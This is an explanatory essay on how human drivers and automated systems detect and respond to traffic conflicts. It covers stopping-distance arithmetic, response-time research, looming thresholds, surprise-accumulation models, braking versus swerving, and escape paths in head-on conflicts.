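# Human and Automated Decisions in Driving Emergencies

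## What happens in the seconds before a crash

A traffic conflict is a situation in which two or more road users will collide unless at least one of them acts at once. For example, a child might run out in front of a car, or an oncoming car might drift across the centre line. Most conflicts end without contact because somebody brakes or swerves in time. Until recently a person always had to do this, but in some vehicles a computer now has to do it in the same few seconds.

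In a traffic conflict, road users are approaching each other so closely that they risk colliding if none of them changes course or speed. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from a 1977 paper by P. Cooper and adds that every collision is a conflict until the moment when nobody can prevent it. Researchers therefore learn a good deal about crashes from near misses, which begin in the same way and happen far more often.

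The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For two road users on the same line, it equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) towards a pedestrian standing 20 m away has a time to collision of 1.5 s. If the pedestrian is replaced by a car approaching at the same speed, the closing speed doubles and the time to collision halves to 0.75 s. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), a study of traffic at a tunnel toll plaza, uses two common cut-offs, classing encounters below 3 s as slight conflicts and those below 1.5 s as severe.

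### Noticing, predicting, choosing, acting

A driver facing a possible crash has to notice that something is there, predict where it is going, choose a response, and then carry it out with the pedals or the wheel. Prediction matters because a child on the pavement is no danger unless she is about to leave it. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a handbook for American highway designers, describes a similar sequence in which drivers detect a condition, recognise the threat in it, select a speed and path, and execute the manoeuvre.

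Response time runs from the first sign of a conflict to the first braking or steering in response, so it includes noticing, predicting and choosing. The evasive manoeuvre that follows is any braking, steering, accelerating or combination of these done to avoid the collision. Highway designers often measure response time from the moment an object comes into view. That is also the first sign of conflict when the object is a fallen tree, but a pedestrian may be in plain sight for ten seconds before she turns towards the road. In that case, response time as defined here starts when she turns.

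Drivers do not always finish one step before they begin the next. A driver may lift a foot from the accelerator before knowing exactly why. Separating the steps still helps explain what went wrong, because a driver who never saw a cyclist failed in a different way from one who saw her but expected her to wait, even if the damage is identical.

### How far a car travels before it stops

While the driver is still responding, the car carries on at its original speed. Only then does it begin to slow. If *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the car, the distance needed to stop is

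*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The first term is the road covered before the brakes come on, the second the road covered while they work.

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) whose brakes slow it by 7 m/s every second takes about 12.8 m to stop once braking begins. A driver who responds in 1.5 s travels 20.1 m before braking and needs about 33 m in all. A driver who responds in 0.5 s travels 6.7 m before braking and needs about 19.5 m. If a pedestrian is 20 m ahead, the second driver stops with half a metre to spare. The first hits the pedestrian at the full 30 mph, because the car covers the 20 m before braking begins. A driver who responds in 1 s brakes for the last 6.6 m and hits the pedestrian at about 21 mph.

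The slower of these drivers is an ordinary one. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the British road-safety charity Brake, cites a Transport Research Laboratory finding that drivers take an average of 1.5 s to react to an emergency. The official British assumption is 0.67 s, and the difference adds 11 m to the stopping distance at 30 mph. In the United States, *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reports a mean of 1.3 s in crashes and near-crashes that instrumented cars recorded on everyday journeys, with one driver in ten taking longer than 2.2 s. A response of 0.5 s is quicker than the 0.75 to 1.5 s that the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives as the normal range, so it is best thought of as the response of a driver who was already expecting trouble, or of a machine.

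The braking figure is realistic too. In towns and at low speeds, the drivers in the American recordings braked at an average of about 6.9 m/s². Savolainen and colleagues used the same recordings to calculate a mean stopping distance of roughly 32 m at 30 mph, close to the first driver's 33 m. But the distances varied widely, reaching about 52 m at the 90th percentile and 81 m at the 99th. US design rules specify 61 m of clear view on a 30 mph road, which would still be too little for about one driver in twenty.

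The formula slightly overstates how well drivers brake, since it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and stay there. According to the National Academies, drivers tend to brake hardest only towards the end, when the obstacle is close. Braking is also weaker on wet roads. With anti-lock brakes on wet pavement, it averages about 0.53 times the acceleration of gravity, or 5.2 m/s², according to the handbook. At that rate, even the driver with the half-second response fails to stop in 20 m and hits the pedestrian at around 14 mph.

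The same arithmetic shows why time to collision is an imperfect guide to danger. Jiao and colleagues observe that 3 s may be dangerous for vehicles moving fast on a highway but unremarkable for one slowing towards an urban junction. Suppose that a stationary obstacle lies 3 s ahead and the driver uses half of that time to respond. To stop in the remaining distance, the car must brake at *v*/3. At 30 mph that is 4.5 m/s², a firm stop. At 70 mph it is 10.4 m/s², which is 1.5 times as hard as the braking in the example and more than most drivers ever achieve, so the faster car would probably hit the obstacle.

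### Who is watching the road

Kinds of driving automation differ in who has the job of watching the road, but cars with very different kinds can look alike from the street and feel alike from the driver's seat.

With driver assistance, the person is still responsible for watching the road. The system may keep the car in its lane, keep its distance from the car in front, or do both for an hour at a time, but the person is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout based on the industry's standard six-level scale, tells people that they are driving whenever such features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering, and that they must supervise constantly. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page table from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor" for Levels 0, 1 and 2. Level 0 includes momentary emergency interventions,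 so a car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian may still be Level 0, and its driver is responsible for seeing the pedestrian the whole time.

An automated driving system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, with nobody watching the road. The clearest example is a robotaxi with no one in the front seat. When the system is on, the people in the car are passengers, and if a child runs out, the system must notice, predict, choose and act. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the six levels of driving automation, treats avoiding crashes as part of what an automated driving system does, whereas in a less automated car it might be a separate feature.

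At Level 3, the system drives and monitors the road. The person may look away but must stay awake and available to take over when prompted. This arrangement offers little protection in a conflict that unfolds in 1.5 s, because someone who was not watching would have to begin with the first of the four steps.

### Too little time and unclear meaning

Emergencies are hard for two reasons that people often confuse. One is that there is too little time to respond to a clear danger, as with the pedestrian 20 m ahead. Anyone who sees her knows what she is and what to do, and the outcome depends on response time, brakes and speed. Simulation can isolate the effect of time. *OnCue* (2026), for instance, kept the hidden-hazard scenes the same and changed only the seconds available. One automated planner (the software that picks a car's path and speed) collided much less often with 3 s than with 1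 s.

The other difficulty is that, even when there is plenty of time, a scene may be open to several readings that call for different actions. A man standing in the road with his arm raised might be directing traffic, hailing a taxi or waving to a friend. Reacting quickly does not help here, and it can do harm if the reading is wrong. The National Academies note that braking hard for something harmless risks a skid or a rear-end crash when another vehicle is following.

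Highway designers allow drivers more time when a situation is harder to understand. For an ordinary obstacle, their rules give a driver 2.5 s to start braking. Where information is hard to perceive or the decision is complex, the handbook's allowance for a stop rises to 3.0 s on rural roads and 9.1 s on urban ones. At 30 mph, a car would travel 122 m in 9.1 s before braking. These values were made for confusing junctions, signs and lane layouts, where drivers are puzzled but not yet in danger, so they are weak evidence of how long anyone takes in a real emergency. They do suggest that making sense of a cluttered street can take several times as long as reacting to a plain obstacle.

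The two difficulties can also occur together. For example, a car is travelling at 30 mph down a street of parked vans. Sixty metres ahead, a woman stands at the kerb with a bicycle, her back to the traffic. She might be about to load it into a van, wait for a gap, or wheel it across. The driver has four and a half seconds, which is plenty of time, but can't tell what she will do, so the car keeps its speed. When the car is 30 m away, the bicycle's front wheel rolls into the lane. She may only be turning it round, so her intention is still unclear, but now there is also too little time. A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond needs 33 m to stop. Even if the driver started to respond immediately, the car would hit her at about 14 mph, and waiting half a second to see what she does would raise that to nearly 30 mph.

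Holding speed at 60 m probably did not feel like a decision to the driver, but it used up the time they had to respond to either interpretation of the scene.

### The speed chosen beforehand

If the driver had slowed to 20 mph on first seeing the woman, the car could have stopped in 19 m with the same 1.5 s response time and the same brakes. When the wheel rolled out 30 m ahead, the driver would have had 11 m to spare, enough to keep watching for about 1.2 s before having to respond. The driver could have decided to slow down without working out what the woman was doing, because seeing that one of the possibilities was bad was reason enough.

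Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it covers during the response and quadruples the distance it covers under braking, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The table shows the effect of speed when a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead on a dry road and the car brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed when the pedestrian appears | Response in 1.5 s | Response in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
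| 20 mph | Needs 19 m; stops in time | Needs 10 m; stops in time |
| 30 mph | Needs 33 m; hits at 30 mph | Needs 19.5 m; stops in time |
| 40 mph | Needs 50 m; hits at 40 mph | Needs 32 m; hits at about 29 mph |

The slow responder at 20 mph does better than the quick one at 40 mph. At 40 mph, braking alone takes almost 23 m, so no driver, human or automated, could stop in 20 m, even with a response time of zero. Anyone who compares two drivers by response time alone will miss this, and may credit a driver for fast reactions that were needed only because of the speed.

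Britain's Highway Code asks drivers to act before an emergency begins. Its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells them to anticipate what pedestrians, especially children, might do, and to be ready to adjust their speed as a precaution. It also tells them to keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. That distance may be shorter than it feels. The National Academies warn that on low-beam headlights at 60 km/h (37 mph) or more, most drivers who come upon an unexpected dark object will detect it too late to stop. By then, even an alert driver with good brakes can only reduce the speed of the impact or try to steer around the object.

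## How drivers notice a hazard and how long it takes

A real driver's response time varies from one hazard to another, unlike the fixed time of 0.5 s, 1 s or 1.5 s given to each driver in the stopping-distance examples. The same person may brake well under a second after one hazard appears and three seconds after another, and much of the difference comes from how the hazard develops.

### The idea of a fixed response time

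Psychologists long assumed that the brain takes a certain amount of time for each step between noticing a hazard and acting on it, and they called the total the perception-response time. On this view, it depends mainly on the driver and on whether they were expecting trouble.

The best-known figures come from a review that Marc Green published in 2000. He estimated that drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 s to react to an event they fully expect, 1.25 s to react to one that is unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 s to react to a real surprise, such as something suddenly entering the car's path (as recounted in Markkula, Engström and colleagues, *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, 2016).

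In the same year, Heikki Summala objected that these values don't account for urgency. He estimated from on-road data that unwarned drivers brake after 1.0 to 1.3 s on average when an obstacle is about 4 s away. If a scene is urgent enough, drivers can respond within a second even to a highly unexpected event.

Later evidence favours Summala. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car in front braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 s to 1.5 s across studies, and the time gap between the two cars when the front one began to brake explained 88% of the variance in these averages. Differences between the groups of drivers can therefore explain little of the variation between studies, though people within a single study still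 differ a good deal.

### Seeing that the gap is closing

The gap matters because of what a driver can see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image in the driver's eye grows, which is the cue known as looming. An object of width *W* at distance *d* fills an angle of roughly *W*/*d* radians. If the gap is closing at speed *v*, the angle grows at

looming rate ≈ *W*·*v*/*d*²

At a given closing speed, the image of a car ahead grows at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so it hardly grows when the car is far away and grows rapidly when the car is close. Dividing the visual angle of the car by that angle's rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the distance divided by the closing speed, which is the time to collision. In principle, a driver can therefore see how many seconds are left without knowing the distance or the speed, but only once the image is growing fast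 enough to notice.

A driver who can detect a looming rate of 0.003 radians per second can notice the gap to a 1.8 m wide car closing from about 77 m away if the closing speed is 10 m/s. That is 7.7 s before impact. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the driver can notice it from about 134 m away, but only 4.5 s before impact. The time is shorter because tripling the closing speed increases the noticing distance by a factor of only 1.7.

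The looming threshold of 0.003 is optimistic. Green's *Rear End Collisions* traces it to highly optimized experiments and puts the threshold for ordinary drivers in good daylight at 0.004 to 0.008. An estimate from accident data is as high as 0.0275. Green also distinguishes seeing motion from acting on it, noting that drivers in recordings of everyday driving do not respond reliably until looming reaches about 0.02.

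| Looming rate (radians per second) | Closing at 10 m/s | Closing at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003, best experimental conditions | 77 m, 7.7 s left | 134 m, 4.5 s left |
| 0.004, lower end of Green's realistic range | 67 m, 6.7 s left | 116 m, 3.9 s left |
| 0.008, upper end of that range | 47 m, 4.7 s left | 82 m, 2.7 s left |
| 0.02, reliable response | 30 m, 3.0 s left | 52 m, 1.7 s left |

Suppose a driver doing 30 m/s (67 mph) is approaching a stationary car. With a response time of 1.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², stopping takes about 109 m. A driver who starts to respond at 116 m stops just short of the car, but one who starts at 82 m can't stop in time. At 52 m even an instant response would be too late, because braking alone takes 64 m. The response distances of 116, 82 and 52 m are extrapolations. Green points out that the thresholds come from studies of one car following another,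 and that nobody has measured them in drivers who meet a stationary vehicle at freeway speed.

Green describes a collision that fits the pattern. A driver doing 60 to 65 mph saw a stationary tanker truck about 12 s before hitting it, but took it to be moving at normal speed. The driver noticed a problem four or five seconds before impact and recognized an emergency at about three seconds. Green calculated that the looming rate was only just becoming perceptible 4.5 s before impact.

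The driver could not have known from looming alone that the truck had stopped, because at a given distance looming depends only on relative speed. A driver doing 60 mph behind a vehicle doing 20 mph sees the same growth as a driver doing 40 mph towards a parked one. Drivers therefore rely on experience to judge whether the vehicle ahead is moving, and on a freeway they expect that it is.

Markkula and colleagues studied when drivers braked in 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes, all rear-end conflicts involving cars, trucks or buses in real traffic. They measured the width of the vehicle ahead in successive video images, calculated the looming, and fitted a simple curve to each driver's deceleration to find when braking began. They measured urgency as the looming rate divided by the size of the image, which is one over the time to collision. Braking typically began less than a second after urgency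 reached a threshold, and sooner still in the most urgent cases. If a driver brakes 3 s after the brake lights ahead come on, most of those 3 s may have passed before there was much looming to respond to.

### Surprise and the build-up of evidence

Drivers often see strong looming and rightly do nothing. A driver behind a car that is slowing to turn off the road may close in on purpose, expecting it to be gone in a moment. If that car stops halfway through the turn, the looming no longer fits what the driver expected, and the driver has to brake at once.

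In Engström and colleagues' account, a driver begins with a prior belief about what other road users will do, for example that the car ahead will keep going. The driver has no need to change plans while the evidence fits this belief. Conflicting evidence is surprising, and as it accumulates, the driver comes to believe that the car ahead is braking and a collision is coming. The driver acts when this new belief is strong enough. "Belief" here means a set of probabilities and need not involve conscious thought.

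One measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the driver gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an event given a 50% chance has a surprise of 0.7, and one given a 1% chance has a surprise of 4.6. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, 2023) gives the example of a car on a highway with its turn signal on. The car may change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten to turn the signal off, and neither outcome surprises anyone. If the same car brakes hard for a pedestrian whom the driver behind has not seen, that driver may be very surprised.

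In the computer version of the model, surprise *s* feeds a running total *A*, which changes according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*s*(*t*) + *λ*·*A*(*t*) + noise

Here *k* sets how much weight surprise gets, and the *λ* term is a leak that makes old evidence fade. The driver begins the evasive manoeuvre when *A* reaches a threshold *T*. With a steady surprise *s* and no leak or noise, *A* reaches the threshold after *T*/(*k*·*s*) seconds, so doubling the surprise halves the time. This is why drivers respond faster to a car that brakes hard than to one that slows gently.

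A driver with a low threshold responds quickly but also brakes hard for things that would not have become dangerous. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but means some responses come too late.

Drivers in head-on conflicts tend to take longer to brake when they have more time. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator data with recordings of real driving. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line 2.5 s before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.0 s before impact, which is 1.5 s after the crossing. When the car crossed about 3.5 s before impact, they began to brake about 1.3 s before impact, or 2.2 s after the crossing, so most of the extra second passed before they braked.

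Muttart and colleagues think drivers wait deliberately, because the other driver may steer back. When the other driver did steer back, delayed responses were associated with successful avoidance. But response times would be much the same if drivers were slowly accumulating weak evidence, and averages like these cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Conflicts with no clear beginning

A pedestrian turning towards the road gives a clear moment from which to measure a driver's reaction time, but many conflicts have no such moment. For example, a car on a side road might approach a junction at a steady speed, in view of a driver on the main road for several seconds. It should give way, but it drives straight out. The danger lay in the car's failure to slow down, so no change in its motion marks when the hazard began. Measuring from when the car comes into view is misleading, but so is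 measuring from when it crosses the line, which may make the main-road driver's reaction seem almost instant.

Engström and colleagues measure response time from the first surprising observation. Under one of their rules, the car on the side road becomes surprising when it can no longer stop at the line without braking harder than 3 m/s², roughly the limit of normal braking. Until then, the driver on the main road has no good reason to think anything is wrong. The car reaches this point 30 m (2.2 s) before the line at 30 mph, and 13 m (1.5 s) before it at 20 mph.

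The rule gives an answer where older definitions gave none, but it relies on a convention about normal braking and an assumption about what the driver expected. Engström and colleagues accept that American and French drivers might expect different things from the same scene, in which case the timing of their responses would start at different moments.

### Timing drivers in real crashes and near-crashes

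To test the idea, Engström and colleagues used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers with equipment fitted to their cars. They focused on rear-end conflicts and had people mark three moments in each recording.

The first mark shows the onset of surprise. When the car ahead brakes, this is the first surprising brake light or the first visible surprising deceleration, whichever is earlier. A brake light on an open freeway counts as surprising, but one at a red signal or behind a visible queue does not, because any driver would expect it.

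The second mark is the moment looming reaches 0.05 radians per second, when the driver can hardly doubt that the gap is closing. The time between the first two marks is the ramp-up time, a rough measure of how slowly the evidence arrived. The third mark is the start of the evasive manoeuvre, which the annotators identified from the car's deceleration. Two people placed the first two marks separately and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 s or more.

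This was slow work, and the sample is small. Of 60 events that the researchers examined, 36 survived. They dropped 14 because the driver had looked away and one because the driver was drowsy, and most of the rest because the driver never responded or the looming could not be tracked. The best straight line through the remaining events was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver responds in about 0.63 s when the evidence of a hazard is sudden and unmistakable, and in about 1.57 s when it builds over a ramp-up time of 2 s. Green's 1.25 s for brake lights is about twice as long as the first time and about 0.3 s shorter than the second. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in these drivers' response times.

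The researchers then applied the formula to four simulator studies that they had not used to fit it. In each study, the car ahead braked unexpectedly.

| Time gap when the car ahead braked | How hard it braked (*g* = gravity) | Ramp-up time | Average response observed | Response predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 *g* | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 *g* | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
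| 1.5 s | 0.51 *g* | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 *g* | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The formula explained 62% of the variance in these averages, even though three of the four ramp-up times were longer than any in the data it was based on. In the slowest case, its prediction was 0.8 s too low. No fixed figure could fit averages that range from about 1 s to more than 3 s. However, this comparison covers only four studies, one of which had just eight drivers. The researchers also acknowledge that the value of 0.05 is somewhat arbitrary, since they chose it partly because it made the line fit well.

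The straight line shows that response time depends on the situation, but it is weaker evidence that surprise accumulates in drivers' heads as the equation describes. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. They note that Engström's team fitted its accumulator only to response times generated by the straight line, not directly to human responses.

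Across the 28 publications, accumulation models often described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a fixed threshold did. There were exceptions. A statistical regression did better in one braking study, and a simpler threshold model matched the data in more conditions in one study of pedestrians. Most of the models were not tested on new data, and 23 of the publications share at least one author with the review. The evidence that response timing depends on the situation is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism. Waymo nevertheless builds its computer models of a careful human driver on the accumulation framework.

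### Distraction, darkness, fatigue and alcohol

The 0.63 s figure applies to drivers who were watching the road and showed no sign of impairment. A driver who looks away misses most of the evidence of a hazard. In a study of 60 drivers over more than 6,500 miles, NHTSA found that people following another car tend to look away when its image is not growing, however near it is. This habit is reasonable unless the car ahead brakes during the glance.

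Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 1.5 s (20 m) apart. The driver behind looks down for 2 s, just as the car in front starts braking at 6 m/s². When the driver looks up, the gap has shrunk to 8 m and is closing at 12 m/s. The looming rate is more than 0.2 radians per second, far above any threshold, so the driver recognises the hazard immediately. But even with a response time of 0.63 s, the driver's car covers the remaining distance before the brakes come on, so the glance causes the crash even if the driver responds very quickly afterwards.

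Drivers may still take in some evidence of a hazard while looking away from the road. One model in Bontje and colleagues' review fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it still included looming, at a reduced weight, during glances off the road.

Drivers can keep their eyes on the road during a phone conversation, but several experiments found that hands-free calls still delay braking. Engström, Aust and Viström, in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure* (2010), question how far this finding applies to real emergencies, because the experiments often repeated the braking event until drivers half expected it. Engström, Markkula and colleagues, in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (2018), suggest an explanation in which conversation impairs tasks that need deliberate control but not automatic ones. Braking when the image of an object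 ahead grows rapidly may be automatic, but working out what a hesitant pedestrian intends probably is not. If so, studies of sudden braking could miss much of the harm that phone calls do.

Darkness makes it harder for drivers to see that they are closing on a vehicle ahead. Green notes that low contrast, dim light and fog all raise the threshold for seeing motion. If the threshold doubled from 0.004 to 0.008, a driver closing at 30 m/s would notice at 82 m instead of 116 m, more than a second later. When only the tail lights are visible, the driver has to rely on the two lights moving apart, which Green expects to be harder to detect than a whole vehicle appearing to grow.

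Fatigue and alcohol could slow the build-up of evidence in the same framework. If either halved the weight *k* that a driver gives to surprise, the time to reach the threshold would double. The halving is only an illustration, as the crash recordings provide no measured value. Markkula and colleagues left out 13 events in which the driver's eyes had closed, possibly from drowsiness, and Engström and colleagues excluded drivers recorded as sleepy or intoxicated. These exclusions suit a study of attentive drivers, but the resulting response times are too short for tired or drunk drivers. Some impaired drivers may still have been included, because intoxication is hard to recognize on video.

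## How drivers choose between braking and swerving

A driver who has recognised a conflict can brake, steer or do both, and the choice depends largely on how much time is left. For *Emergency Manuever Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator*, Lechner and Malaterre (1991) had 49 people drive a simulator along a country road at 90 to 100 km/h (56 to 62 mph). The drivers thought they were getting used to its handling. Then a car waiting at a stop sign on the right pulled out and stopped in the middle of the road, when they were 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 s away from it.

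Four out of five drivers hit the car. Most of them braked, but the less time they had, the more likely they were to swerve left. Lechner and Malaterre concluded that more drivers would have avoided the crash if they had been more ready to swerve, and that quicker reactions would not have helped much.

A driver doing 95 km/h who takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 76 m to stop. At 2.0 s before impact at that speed, a stationary car is only 53 m away, and the driver hits it at about 65 km/h. With 2.4 s left the impact is at about 48 km/h, and with 2.8 s left it is at about 20 km/h. Responding 0.2 s sooner would shorten the stopping distance by 5 m, which is enough to prevent the collision only in the 2.8 s case.

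### Braking distance and swerving distance

Swerving can work when there is no longer room to stop. If a car can accelerate sideways at *b*, it moves a distance *y* to the side in a time of

*t* = √(2*y*/*b*)

At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a car takes about 0.9 s to move 2 m to the side, whatever its forward speed. In that time a car doing 30 mph covers 12 m of road, slightly less than the 12.8 m it needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s². A car doing 60 mph covers 24 m but needs 51 m to stop.

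On these figures, braking takes less road than swerving below about 28 mph and more above it. The comparison slightly understates the road needed to swerve, because the car is still heading sideways after it has moved the 2 m and the driver has to straighten it. Tyre grip is also limited, so a driver braking as hard as possible has little left for turning. Even so, a driver on a fast road may still be able to steer round an obstacle for more than a second after it has become impossible to stop.

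### Why people brake first

Malaterre (1989), in *What Does a Driver in Emergency Situation*, asked people to judge whether braking or swerving was still possible in various situations. They generally saw the advantages of swerving, but their judgements varied so much that they had probably never learned to rely on them. In simulated emergencies, people preferred to brake first and then, if necessary, swerve in front of the obstacle or behind it. They swerved without braking only when they could not brake and when visibility and space were critical.

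This preference for braking can lead to crashes that steering would have avoided. Weber's 2015 dissertation, *Standardreaktionen in kritischen Fahrsituationen* ("Standard reactions in critical driving situations"), describes a French analysis in which 43% of the crashes were avoidable. Steering would have been enough to avoid two thirds of those, yet most of the drivers had braked. Weber also cites Adams's 1994 review of eleven studies, which found the same tendency and suggested that drivers may be unwilling to leave their lane, may not know what else the car can do, or may prefer the collision in front of them to the risk of causing a different one.

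A driver who brakes in a straight line but can't stop in time usually hits the original obstacle at a lower speed, whereas one who swerves unsuccessfully may hit a tree or a cyclist at close to the original speed.

People swerve more when there seems to be little to hit. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) describes a simulator study in which a rock suddenly appeared in the road. Most of the surprised drivers only steered, and none of those who only braked avoided the rock. The rock was small compared with the lane and there was no oncoming traffic, so steering around it was unusually safe.

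Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues (2020), in *Driver Response to Left Incurring Path Intrusions at Sign-Controlled Intersections*, found that drivers who both braked and steered took the longest to respond and were more likely to collide. Drivers who respond late may be the ones who end up trying both, so the finding doesn't show that the combination caused the collisions.

Weber tested shorter times with a "vehicle in the loop", a real car on a closed track whose driver sees a simulated road. Sixty-four people drove at about 70 km/h (43 mph) along a road where they had priority. At two of the ten junctions, a car approached slowly from the right, then accelerated across the road when the driver was 1.0 to 1.6 s from the point where their paths met. In the main analysis, just over a fifth of the drivers with 1.6 s left avoided the car, while all of those with the three shorter times hit it.

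When drivers had less time, fewer only braked and more swerved, usually to the left, the direction the other car was moving. Those who swerved right, behind the other car, did so only after braking. Many drivers also failed to brake as hard as the situation required.

### An oncoming car at three angles

Head-on conflicts are rarer than conflicts at junctions but more often deadly. Riexinger, Gopiao and colleagues report that head-on crashes made up 2.7% of police-recorded crashes and 10.9% of fatal ones in the United States in 2019. Drivers also find head-on conflicts harder to judge, because the oncoming driver may be drifting, turning or about to correct a mistake.

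In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each of the 64 participants faced only one surprise, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. An oncoming car suddenly steered out of its lane towards the participant's side of the road. The time to collision when it began to steer was the same for everyone, and only the angle differed.

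In the steep version, the oncoming car cut sharply across the participant's path towards the edge of the road, opening a gap behind it. In the shallow version, it came only partly into the participant's lane, leaving room to squeeze past on the side nearer the shoulder. In the medium version, it headed straight for the participant.

| Path of the oncoming car | Drivers | Avoided it | Collided | Usual way out |
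|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 21 | 19 | 2 | Steering towards the opposite lane, behind the other car |
| Medium | 22 | 3 | 19 | None |
| Shallow | 21 | 20 | 1 | Steering towards the shoulder |

The groups were small, but a gap between 90% and 14% is far too large to be due to chance. Drivers had equal time, and the medium version also had an escape path, so neither factor can explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues attribute the collisions to uncertainty. A car coming straight at a driver may continue across the lane or return to its own, and each possibility calls for steering in a different direction.

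Uncertainty may not be the whole explanation. In the steep version the gap opened by itself, and in the shallow version the driver only had to move slightly to the side. In the medium version the driver probably had to move further as well as choose a direction, and the experiment did not vary these two difficulties separately.

Drivers first reacted late, typically 3.5 to 4.5 s after the oncoming car began to steer, though that car was still in its own lane for part of that time. They began to brake at about the same time in all three versions. They steered earliest in the shallow version and latest in the steep one, probably because many drivers in the steep version first braked to let the other car cross and then steered only to make a final adjustment. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main outcomes with a computer model in *Active inference as a model of collision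 avoidance behavior in human drivers*. In one run of the medium version, the model's car edged towards the shoulder, reversed its steering and still collided.

Braking first makes sense here, although it cannot end a head-on conflict by itself because the other car keeps coming. If two cars are 80 m apart and each is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), they will meet in 2.0 s. If one driver immediately brakes at 7 m/s², they will meet in 2.6 s. The extra 0.6 s may be enough for the other car to clear the lane. If it isn't, the cars will collide at a combined speed of 22 m/s instead of 40 m/s.

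### Escape paths as sets of positions

The idea that drivers look for a way out goes back at least to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks described a "field of safe travel". *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) quotes their description of it as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". The field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, and it is narrower at speed because the car cannot turn as sharply.

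Engineers can calculate something similar with reachable sets. A car's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy after a given time, within assumed limits on how hard it can brake, accelerate and turn. Under those assumptions, an escape path is certain to avoid another car if every position along it is one that the driver's car can reach and the other car cannot reach at the same moment.

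Uncertainty about the other car enlarges its set and leaves less of the road free. For a simple case, take an oncoming car heading straight at the driver. Both cars have width *w*, the driver can accelerate sideways at *b*, and the other car might accelerate sideways at anything up to *c*, in either direction. If they will meet in *T* seconds, the driver is sure to get clear by steering only if

½·*b*·*T*² ≥ *w* + ½·*c*·*T*²

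The left side is how far the driver can move, and the right side is the width of a car plus how far the other car might follow. The table applies this to cars 1.8 m wide and a driver who can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s².

| What the oncoming car might do | Time the driver needs | Sideways movement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exactly to its path | 0.85 s | 1.8 m |
| Turn either way at up to 2 m/s² | 1.1 s | 3.0 m |
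| Turn either way at up to 4 m/s² | 1.9 s | 9.0 m |
| Turn as sharply as the driver | No time is enough | None is enough |

Moving 3 m sideways takes the other car well out of its lane, and moving 9 m takes it off most two-lane roads. A driver who allows for everything the other car could physically do may therefore find no escape path that is certain to be safe, although an observer who knows where the other car went can point to several.

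Drivers act without certainty, and a calculation that requires it can be too cautious to use. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out that the reachable sets of other road users become unrealistically large over longer periods. One remedy is to count only the actions that a driver could reasonably foresee. *The Field of Safe Motion*, by Johnson, Engström and Victor, takes this approach in a model that checks whether a driver still has a collision-free "out" at each moment. The result then depends on what counts as foreseeable, which is a judgement about both behaviour and physics.

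### Waiting for the other driver to commit

A driver facing an oncoming car can reduce uncertainty about its path by waiting, because the car can reach fewer places as it gets closer. But waiting also leaves the driver with fewer options. In the example above, a driver with less than 0.85 s left cannot steer clear of the car, even knowing exactly where it will go.

The late braking that Muttart and colleagues found in head-on conflicts leaves little margin for a swerve. Drivers also varied widely, with a standard deviation half the mean, so some must have responded much later than average, when they had hardly any time to do anything useful.

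The researchers found that waiting was linked to success when the other driver steered back. This is partly to be expected, because a conflict that the other driver resolves will end well for anyone who has done nothing rash in the meantime. In the medium version of the Leeds experiment, the oncoming car never turned back, so waiting would have used up the time to escape.

Muttart and colleagues found that drivers steered right, away from the oncoming lane, when that side was clear. If there was any obstacle on the right, they rarely steered that way and were likely to steer left instead. A crash diagram that leaves out parked cars or a ditch on the right may therefore make a driver who swerved into the oncoming lane look reckless.

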